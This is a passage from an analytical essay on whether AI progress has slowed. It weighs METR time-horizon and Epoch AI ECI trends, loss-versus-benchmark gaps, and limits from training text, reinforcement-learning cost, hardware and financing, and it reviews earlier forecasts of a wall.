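Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tests the later acceleration more formally by comparing eight kinds of curve on four measures. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, then checked how well it predicted the next six months. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best overall choice was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and a shallower one for the models before them. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't establish a precise growth rate.

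On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best. In this test, models write code without outside tools and get only five attempts to submit a working version. Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

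The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI acknowledges that progress may not have sped up as much in other areas. But even on WeirdML, scores improved steadily.

METR's long-run estimate was that time horizons doubled every six or seven months, but recent growth has been faster. The METR researcher noted in January 2026 that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper, which works out to a doubling every three and a half months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the chart METR used before its November update. At that rate, the horizon becomes eight times longer in a year, compared with less than four times longer if it doubles every six and a half months.

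### Why METR is running out of tasks

To measure a model's horizon precisely, METR needs plenty of tasks the model can do and plenty it can't. By early 2026, the best models were solving some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours. METR later corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the estimate to 12 hours.

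METR had already enlarged the suite in January, raising the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the lengths of the other 26. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Because the estimates are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high, which would make the best models' horizons look too long.

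Near the edge of the suite, passing more easy tasks can also lower a model's estimated horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The easy failures had made the fitted curve shallower, so it reached 50% success at a longer task length.

The trend is much more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error as large as the difference between one person's time and another's could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon, which leaves the doubling time the same. An error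 that grows with task length would change the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler couldn't rule one out because METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people.

Some tenfold increases in the horizon are also harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Using 228 tasks and 26 AIs, he found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AIs as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Most of the rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 was in the easier range, and nearly all the progress since has been in the harder one.

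Longer tasks would fix the shortage, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month off to do it. The METR researcher also points out that long horizons are hard to interpret. Every task in the suite is self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others.

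METR's November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. METR had models design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even the current horizons are a poor guide to real work. He compares data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI with a benchmark horizon he calculated from ECI scores. At 80% reliability, his benchmark horizon for September was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times the internal estimate for OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one for Google (about 9 minutes).

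Naam's benchmark figure seems too high. If Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of just over an hour had doubled every four months, it would have reached about four hours by September. Even four hours would be about 20 times OpenAI's internal figure, so he is right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of real tasks a company can safely hand over. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew from June to October, though much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts implied. That is evidence of slower progress on real work, but not of a plateau.

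### Better scores at the same loss

OpenAI's loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but its ECI score rose by 27 points. That is more than the whole distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Several pairs of models with nearly the same loss show the same thing. (Anthropic's figure is on its own scale.)

| Earlier and later model | Loss of both | Gain in ECI | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
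| GPT-4o and o3 | 0.90 | 18.3 points | 11 months |
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 | About 0.88 | 21.0 points | 14 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 11.8 points | 8 months |

Epoch AI currently scores GPT-4o at 128.8 and o3 at 147.1, a slightly smaller gap than in the table oaoage published, which listed 127 and 149. The 90% confidence intervals for the current scores are still more than 14 points apart, so measurement error can't explain the gap between the two models.

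Lower loss also helped, as GPT-4.5 scored 8.8 points higher than GPT-4o, but o3 scored another 9.4 points higher. Techkoll reports that Kaplan saw the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved results on measures such as the ECI but barely changed loss.

All three pairs gained between 17 and 20 points a year at a fixed loss, far more than the 6.9 points a year that Ivanov found for open-weight models. The results are consistent because Ivanov studied only reasoning models, while each pair compares a model from before reasoning training with one from after it, so its gain includes the one-off benefit of learning to reason. From o3 to GPT-5.2, both reasoning models with similar losses, OpenAI's models gained about 9.6 points a year, much closer to Ivanov's figure.

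Ivanov's formula, based on each model's loss and release date, explained 90% of the variation in scores after he adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers. Simple changes to the method made little difference. The release date stands in for everything that improved over time apart from the loss, including post-training and longer reasoning. Because the formula groups these improvements together, it doesn't show how much further any one of them could improve.

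A company whose pretraining stalled could therefore expect a large immediate gain from adding reasoning, then slower progress. OpenAI kept improving through its flat years, but it could introduce reasoning models only once.

### Why didn't the scores speed up with the loss?

In 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall several times as fast as before, but neither the ECI nor METR's capability index, the MCI, clearly began to rise faster at the same time. OpenAI's main models gained about 13.5 ECI points a year from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 9.6 from o3 to GPT-5.2. Most of these scores are uncertain by two or three points, so this increase could be due to chance.

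Three METR researchers offered an explanation in a note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. They think a model's benchmark scores depend on both how well its base model predicts text and how effectively it uses additional tokens when it answers. Loss measures only how well the model predicts text, while the benchmarks behind the ECI and MCI also reward effective use of tokens because they let models write at length. The researchers suggest that the balance between these two abilities has shifted over time in OpenAI's models.

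For example, suppose OpenAI gained 12 ECI points from better reasoning and 2 from better prediction in 2025, then 6 from reasoning and 8 from prediction in 2026. The total would be 14 points in both years, so the ECI line would stay straight even though the loss curve bent sharply.

The explanation is right only if gains from reasoning slowed down at about the time gains from prediction sped up. The two changes could be linked, because a company that moves chips and researchers into pretraining has fewer left for reinforcement learning. Researchers could test the idea by limiting old and new models to very short answers. If METR's researchers are right, scores under that limit should have started rising faster in 2026. They present the idea as a possible explanation in a note that METR reviewed less than its usual reports.

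It may also be too early to see a bend in the trend. GPT-5.5 still had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so most of the improvement in loss came with models released after April 2026, and only a few months of scores can reflect that improvement.

### GPT-6 Astra's flat result at launch

The best evidence for a levelling off at GPT-6 itself comes from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. On its Intelligence Index, a combined score from varied tasks, GPT-6 Astra did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, released eight weeks earlier. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that Astra needed fewer tokens but that OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much for each one. Overall, customers paid more for roughly the same performance on the kinds of work in the index.

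Artificial Analysis found a clear improvement on its other main index, which tests models as coding agents. Astra scored 67, matching Fable 5 at less than half the cost, though Fable 5.1 led with 70. Astra also scored far higher than Sol on ARC-AGI-3, even when both used the same harness. An average of many tests can stay flat while a model improves greatly at a few things, particularly if the company trained it for them.

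The two releases were only eight weeks apart, so the flat score is less worrying than it would be over a longer period. At 14 ECI points a year, the expected gain over eight weeks is about 2 points, which is less than the uncertainty in many models' scores.

Extending Epoch AI's trend from June puts the record ECI score at about 168 by mid-November 2026, with a 90% range of 165 to 174. According to Hong, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the ECI that month, so Fable 5 no longer held the record. A top score below 165 would be the first real sign of a slowdown since reasoning models arrived.

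### Did the pace double once or twice?

The near-doubling that METR found at Anthropic from October 2025 looks like a second acceleration, which would suggest that the trend keeps speeding up rather than having changed pace only once. METR thought the near-doubling was probably due mostly to AI's help with research. The estimate is uncertain, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI).

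The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), instead attributes the frontier's 2024 acceleration to OpenAI, whose models held most of the records at the time. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only about a year later, and its models caught up. If the frontier had doubled its pace twice, it would now be moving four times as fast as at the start, and it isn't. nostalgebraist suspects that both accelerations came from the move to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic made later.

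Epoch AI's scores broadly support the description. Anthropic's models gained about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, with no obvious change in pace in late 2024. They gained about 22 points a year between Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5.

The explanation is harder to confirm. Anthropic already had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the theory holds only if Anthropic scaled up this training just months later. METR also saw confidential evidence that outsiders can't weigh. But there is a good reason not to assume that AI assistants caused Anthropic's acceleration: nobody credited them with OpenAI's in 2024, when they were much less useful.

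If nostalgebraist is right, a new method gave each company one lasting increase in its rate of progress, and another increase would need another new method. That would make runaway acceleration less likely, but it wouldn't imply a plateau, because progress at both companies has stayed fast since it sped up.

### Do the units mean anything?

Some critics think all these comparisons of speed rest on a mistake, because benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. To say that progress has sped up, one needs a scale on which every step represents the same amount of improvement, just as every degree on a thermometer represents the same change in temperature.

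The size of an ECI point depends on Epoch AI's assumption that every benchmark follows a stretched or shifted version of one particular S-shaped curve. On the invented benchmark, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as the same amount of progress as a rise from 73% to 88%. These gains are equal because of the assumed curve, and a different curve could fit the scores about as well and give different distances between models.

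Time horizons are measured in hours, but treating the hour as a unit of ability leads to strange conclusions. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly five hours in January 2026 and Opus 4.6's at 12. On that reading, ten weeks of work at Anthropic added more ability than the entire previous history of AI. Taking logarithms avoids this, but it also turns the exponential curve into a fairly straight line much like the ECI's, so whether progress appears to accelerate depends on the choice of axis.

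The tests also changed along with the models. Many new benchmarks appeared around 2024, and they concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the areas where reasoning models do best. If the newer tests separate similar models more sharply, scores can rise faster even if underlying ability isn't improving any faster. METR's suite might have the same flaw, since it combines very short tasks with longer ones, and a long task that requires many correct steps magnifies small differences in reliability. The ECI and the time horizon would then have accelerated together partly because they share this flaw. WeirdML, a single benchmark throughout, showed no acceleration.

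This is a serious objection to the claim that progress became 2.3 times as fast, and would be equally serious if the claim were that its pace had halved. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that progress didn't stop, because stretching or squeezing an axis can bend a straight line but can't make a flat line rise. In Epoch AI's data, 13 models in a row set new records between September 2024 and June 2026, and each would still be a record on any scale that kept the models in the same order.

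However, the order depends on which abilities the benchmarks cover. As with Byrnes's test of chess and sports trivia, new records show only that models were still improving at the things people chose to test.

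## Could data, computing power or money run out first?

Language models were still improving when the GPT-6 generation arrived, but developers need text to train them on, chips to run them on and money to pay for both. If one of these ran short, progress could slow even if a language model could in principle learn to do all human thinking. The case for this kind of wall depends on how much of each input exists and how fast companies are using it.

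### How much human text is there?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (2022), which they have since updated. They started with the roughly 250 billion web pages that Google indexes. An average of about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page, at about 4 bytes per token, gives about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, the researchers put the total at 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

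Much of this text is low quality. Villalobos and colleagues thought developers could use 10% to 40% of it without much harm to the model, but could also train on that part several times. For example, keeping a fifth of the text and counting it four times gives about 400 trillion tokens, their central estimate of the effective stock.

Training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, and the largest in 2024 had 10 to 15 trillion tokens. If growth continued at roughly that pace, a single training run would need the whole effective stock of text in about 2028 (plausible range 2026 to 2032). That run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. Under the old numbering convention, GPT-6 would have taken 10²⁹ operations and, at Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, about 580 trillion tokens. So someone could have predicted a wall at that size from a shortage of text alone.

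Text could run out sooner because companies often "overtrain". They train a smaller model on more text than would give the lowest loss for the compute, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. With five times as many tokens per parameter, training with the same compute takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this would make text run out a year earlier.

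Other human sources wouldn't help for long. Private messages and closed platforms might raise the raw total to 3,000 trillion tokens, but that would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Using them would also seriously violate people's privacy. Ten million people writing all day could produce 70 trillion words a year, but their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Training on the same text again

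One pass through the training text is called an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out what extra epochs are worth. Their largest, with 8.7 billion parameters, went through 44 billion tokens four times and finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. They fitted this formula:

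effective tokens = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first epoch, and R\* is a fitted constant of about 15. The table shows what the formula implies.

| Epochs | Value, as a multiple of one epoch |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 40 | 14.9 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

The first few times training text is repeated, it helps a model almost as much as new text would, but no amount of repetition helps more than having 16 times as much original text. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that mixing in computer code could double the effective number of tokens, even when they tested the models only on ordinary language.

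Repetition can also do harm, which this formula doesn't allow for. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text. A second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after roughly this many epochs:

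epochs ≈ 2.7 × (training tokens / parameters)^0.24

This gives between five and six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter, and between ten and eleven at 300. So although overtraining uses up text faster, it also lets a developer repeat the text more times.

Chai and Xiong predicted that, for a fixed amount of text, there is a best model size and number of epochs, beyond which more compute would make the loss worse. But the models in their main experiment had at most 361 million parameters, and all used one training recipe. Better methods for preventing memorisation might move the limit, and a different model design could make it tighter. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, overfit more to repeated text.

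### Looser filters and synthetic data

Developers could instead keep text they now throw away. One widely used public dataset keeps about 1% of the web pages in its source, leaving 3.8 trillion tokens. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared five filters with no filter on a sample of 670 million tokens. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered sample. Large enough models even benefited from extra documents with their words in random order, perhaps because they could still learn which words tend to appear together.

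So the usable stock of data grows as companies get more compute. But Mohri and colleagues estimated that using all 240 trillion tokens of their source unfiltered might become the best choice only at around 10³⁰ operations, ten times what the old convention implies for GPT-6. Until then, a company would probably loosen its filters gradually.

Models could in principle write an almost unlimited amount of training text, known as synthetic data. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. The main objection is that a model's output has less variety than the human text it learned from. If each generation of models learns from the last one's output, rare facts and unusual styles can disappear. Synthetic data has worked best where a program can check it, as in mathematics, coding and games.

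Rewriting human documents avoids some of this problem, because each new text starts from a real one. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had a model turn web pages into tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, or mathematical explanations. The best share of rewritten text rose from under 10% in their smallest runs to 32% at 10²² operations. A model trained with that share, using about a tenth of the rewriting model's training compute, predicted 10 of 16 kinds of web text better than the rewriting model did, so the rewriting model's ability didn't limit the new model's.

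Roberts and colleagues then tested a harder case, where a developer has little text and no better model to learn from. They trained a rewriter on 5 billion tokens, had it rewrite those same tokens, and trained a new model of the same size on both versions. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the new model beat the best result from repeating the original text. The rewriter had no outside source of facts, so the benefit presumably came from seeing the same content in several forms. If the rewriter is as large as the new model and 32% of the training text is rewritten, their formula implies about 21% more compute than training alone.

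*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports a stronger result, with its synthetic-data method beating training on the same amount of unique human text in models with 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters. It reports no sign of the loss of variety that critics fear.

Given these experiments, a lack of text is unlikely to cause a sudden halt. But they don't show that rewriting could multiply a stock of 100 trillion tokens as well as it multiplied 5 billion. A frontier model may also have already learned most of what a rewrite would make easier to learn.

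### What if better data stops helping?

The quality of training text has mattered a great deal so far. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined publicly known training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while better models and training algorithms cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so a developer could get either without the other.

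A compute-optimal run of that size needs only about 6 billion tokens, and even the 2019 collection had 9 billion, so most of the measured gain probably came from better text rather than more text.

If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. With the model improvements alone, it would have grown about 1.24-fold a year. If curation stopped improving and nothing replaced it, a 44-fold gain would take about 17 years instead of six. Patel and Han warn that the main source of pretraining progress would stall if gains from curation ran out and synthetic data helped little, though they say they have no particular reason to expect this.

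The 12-fold figure probably overstates what data contributes at the frontier. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, whereas large ones can learn from almost anything, as Mohri and colleagues found. Many model improvements also stopped very large training runs from failing or running out of memory, a benefit that small tests can't measure. Some newer filters select text that raises benchmark scores, so benchmark tests may favour them.

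A limit on curation could therefore affect large models sooner but harm them less. AI might also help raise that limit, since choosing training text involves many experiments that an automated researcher could run and score.

### Does reinforcement learning cost too much to scale?

Companies short of good training text could put more compute into reinforcement learning instead. In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that this would soon become extremely expensive.

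His evidence came mainly from charts OpenAI published with o1 and o3. On a competition mathematics test, 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute, which is twice as many orders of magnitude as inference needed.

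Ord then compared both with pretraining. Earlier research suggested that using 100 times as much pretraining compute, the past increase between numbered GPTs, improved performance about as much as using 1,000 times as much inference compute. To match that gain, reinforcement learning would need six orders of magnitude more compute rather than three, or a million times as much.

At first, increasing reinforcement learning tenfold took little compute because companies used so little of it. The table shows how the compute needed for each tenfold increase grows, with pretraining compute set at 1.

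| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |

In July 2025, Elon Musk's xAI presented a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had reached the third row. Ord calculated that raising Grok 4's training compute a millionfold would mean replacing each of its 200,000 GPUs with five data centres, then using five years of the world's electricity. He thought that one more tenfold increase was possible, and that longer reasoning would then be the remaining way to turn compute into ability. Longer reasoning costs money every time someone uses the model.

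The figure of a million is rough, because Ord read one of the slopes from a chart with no numbers on its compute axis, and small changes in such slopes change the result a lot. If reinforcement learning needed 1.5 times as many orders of magnitude as inference instead of twice as many, the figure would fall to about 32,000. That would still be very expensive, so his conclusion about brute-force scaling doesn't depend on the exact number.

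Ord's forecast depends on the methods staying the same. He attributes the inefficiency partly to how little a model learns from each attempt, which yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining. Methods such as SDPO could improve on that by correcting the model at every token. Ord expected appreciable slowing only from 2027, so the ECI's rapid rise through mid-2026 doesn't contradict the forecast.

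The cost of longer reasoning also falls quickly once a model has reached a given level. Epoch AI estimates that it falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. At the faster rate, a task that first cost $50,000 might cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. In "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Earlier estimates collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold to a thousandfold, depending on the test and the measure. Falling costs make existing abilities affordable to more people, but a company trying to reach a new level still has to pay the initial price.

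### How much more pretraining can the hardware support?

Ord also thought the growth of pretraining compute had stalled. Vladimir Nesov, a writer who follows AI hardware closely, replied that it was still growing, on a schedule people could work out from the chips and data centres companies had ordered.

| Year | Training system | Cost | Possible training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-4's | | 2 × 10²⁵ operations |
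| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | $4–5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | $22–35 billion | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028, if the trend held | | $150 billion | |
| 2030, if the trend held | | $900 billion | |

By Nesov's figures, compute rose about 14-fold every two years while the cost rose sixfold. He thought the 2028 figure was barely plausible and expected growth to slow after that. He still expected models trained between 2029 and 2031 to use 100 to 400 times as much compute as the best models in use in late 2025. He estimated that compute would increase 2,000 to 10,000 times in total from 2022 to about 2030, and the top of that range corresponds to GPT-6 under the old convention.

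Nesov also explained why large models had been slow to reach customers. A group of chips with fast links between them can serve a model efficiently only if the model fits in their combined memory. Nvidia's older eight-chip servers had about 1 terabyte of memory, its newer 72-chip systems have 14 to 20, and Google's latest systems have at least 50. Nesov expected that Google and Anthropic could offer models with tens of trillions of parameters from around the end of 2026, but that companies relying on Nvidia would have to wait until 2028 or 2029. A commenter objected that the Chinese company DeepSeek already served a model across 320 chips in ordinary servers, so good engineering may loosen this limit.

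Ord and Nesov disagree less than they seem to. Ord accepts that the scaling laws may well still hold. He argues that companies were increasing compute more slowly than before GPT-4 and that each tenfold increase had become less useful, perhaps because models had already learned from all the books and only poorer text was left.

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between generations of chips.

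The leading companies' computing power can grow faster than the world's supply for a while if they take a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and that most of the world's AI compute is still owned or used by someone other than the top labs. But if two companies each used a tenth of the world's supply, and their use grew fourfold a year while the supply grew 2.5-fold, they would need all of it in less than three and a half years.

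The largest single data centres have grown faster still. Epoch AI measures them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would give the same computing power. The record rose from 100,000 in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, doubling about every seven months. Known plans imply slower growth, from 1.1 million in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, doubling every ten months.

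Companies do not always train models with as much compute as this hardware allows. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used only a small fraction of what the largest sites could deliver in a few months.

Parts and electricity can also hold up construction. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies advanced packaging, which joins the pieces of a chip together, and high-bandwidth memory as the bottlenecks in 2025. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. These shortages have slowed growth but haven't stopped it, because manufacturers and power companies can expand if someone pays for the expansion.

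### Can the money keep growing?

Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and has been growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that pace, an annual rate of $40 billion would rise to $160 billion in late 2027 and $640 billion in late 2028. Anthropic could pay for that only if its revenue or borrowing rose extraordinarily.

The cloud companies that build most of the data centres are near the limit of what they can pay for from their own income. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then need savings, loans or investors to keep expanding.

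The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a supplier invests in a customer that uses the money to buy the supplier's products. If the customer fails, the supplier loses both its investment and its sales. The Bank warns that such connections make trouble in one market more likely to spread to others.

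The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies' AI-related bond issues will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). Their total exposure is just over $4 trillion (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026). That figure is the sum of existing debt, leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment, not a loss.

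Interest rates have risen too, with government bond yields in several rich countries near their highest in two decades. AI investment may be contributing to the rise by increasing demand for capital. The Bank is worried about financial stability but doesn't forecast an end to the AI boom. Its report does describe how money could suddenly run short if investors lost confidence in future earnings and stopped lending before the companies had finished building.

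A shortage of money would slow the growth of computing power but not stop it, because chips would keep getting cheaper. Nesov estimates that a dollar buys about 2.2 times as much computing power every two years. With a fixed budget, a hundredfold increase would take almost 12 years, compared with about three and a half years at the 2022–2026 pace.

### Which limit comes first?

Good human text is likely to run short first. The table shows how many tokens training runs of different sizes need at the standard 20 tokens per parameter and at two degrees of overtraining. Patel and Han report that companies overtrain frontier models by up to a hundredfold.

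| Training run | Standard | 5 times overtrained | 100 times overtrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations (upper limit for most 2026 Claude models) | 18 trillion | 41 trillion | 183 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4, the largest known run, by Epoch AI's estimate) | 41 trillion | 91 trillion | 408 trillion |
| 4 × 10²⁷ (possible on 2026 hardware, according to Nesov) | 115 trillion | 258 trillion | 1,155 trillion |
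| 10²⁹ (GPT-6 under the old convention) | 577 trillion | 1,291 trillion | 5,774 trillion |

The effective stock is about 400 trillion tokens, including repetition. A company that overtrained a hundredfold would use it all in a run the size of Grok 4's, while one that overtrained fivefold would use it all in a run of about 10²⁸ operations. By early 2028, the largest planned data centres could complete a run of that size in a few months. A shortage that changes how companies train their largest models is therefore most likely to begin in 2027 or 2028, but may already have begun for those that overtrain most. Nesov similarly thinks a shortage of text could be a problem for runs on 2026 hardware and probably will be for runs in 2028 to 2030.

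But the shortage of good text hasn't yet stopped pretraining from improving. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell quickly in 2026, two years after the first reports that such text was running out. Companies can ease the shortage by loosening their filters, rewriting documents and finding algorithms that learn more from each token. Each of these may take more compute than using fresh text, which would make companies reach the limit on computing power sooner.

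Money is the harder limit, and it is likely to slow the growth of compute between about 2028 and 2030. Training an old-style GPT-6 in three months would take about 16 million H100-equivalents running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed. Epoch AI estimates that a site with 700,000 of them costs $35 billion, so the whole system would cost about $800 billion at 2026 prices, or perhaps $200 billion by 2030 if Nesov's rate of improvement holds. A few companies might be able to raise that much if AI revenue keeps growing rapidly. A financial crisis could bring the limit forward to any earlier year, and no one could predict it from data on text or chips.

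## How likely is a plateau, and how have earlier forecasts fared?

Shortages of text and money will probably slow the growth of training runs by the end of the decade, but we can't infer from that how likely a plateau is in the next generation or two of models. People have made forecasts about this since before GPT-4, and those who predicted a particular limit at a near date were mostly wrong. Many of the best-known forecasts included neither.

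### Predictions of a wall

Gary Marcus's 2022 essay was the first to mention a wall in its headline, according to *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall* (Lovely, 2026), and a second round of such headlines followed in late 2024. In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave odds on whether scaling would succeed. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics.

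| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Gary Marcus | Deep learning is "hitting a wall" | None |
| December 2023 | Dwarkesh Patel | 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware lead to AGI | 2040 |
| Late 2024 | A forum commenter | GPT-6 "won't be a straightforward scale up of gpt4" | GPT-6's release |
| March 2025 | Thane Ruthenis | Reinforcement learning won't generalise far beyond work that is easy to check | None |
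| March 2025 | AAAI survey | 76% think scaling current approaches is unlikely to produce AGI | None |
| Early 2026 | François Chollet | A leading model will master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year | About March 2027 |

Marcus was wrong if he meant that deep learning was about to stop improving. GPT-4 came out a year later, and the record ECI score has since risen by another 36 points. But he mostly argued that models fail on unfamiliar inputs, and a general rise in scores doesn't refute that. He also wasn't making a forecast about GPT-6.

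Patel wrote his post as a debate between two invented characters, a Believer and a Skeptic, and ended with his own odds. He gave a 70% chance that language models, helped by better algorithms, would lead to AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that the Skeptic was right and nothing much like a language model would get there. These odds omit some possibilities, such as language models leading to AGI in 2045. Because the 70% includes better algorithms, it is not an estimate of whether scale alone is enough. Nobody can score the odds before 2040 unless people agree sooner that AGI has arrived.

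The characters' arguments are easier to check. The Skeptic thought that training an AI to write a scientific paper reliably would take 10³⁵ operations and about 100,000 times more text than seemed to exist. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a billionth of that compute, and OpenAI's agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Models still write poor papers on open research questions, but such a large shortage of compute no longer looks like the reason.

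The Skeptic also objected that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning could increase a model's underlying abilities. OpenAI released o1 nine months later. The Believer had described fairly well how reinforcement learning might do this. Once a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of 100, training can reward that attempt and raise the success rate to 10 in 100 and then 90.

The Believer used "GPT-6 level" to mean 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, and argued that the world could build such a system for less than 1% of its GDP. The $800 billion estimate for this at 2026 prices is roughly consistent with that claim. Nobody has built a model of that size, so the Believer's expectations for it remain untested.

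**The forum commenter** was right about how companies would build GPT-6. OpenAI credits several kinds of improvement for Astra, and its loss has fallen much further than extra compute alone could explain. The commenter also thought scaling compute and data beyond GPT-5's level would waste money, because there was already enough of both for AGI and algorithms were the real constraint. This forecast concerned where progress would come from, so it doesn't count as a prediction of a plateau.

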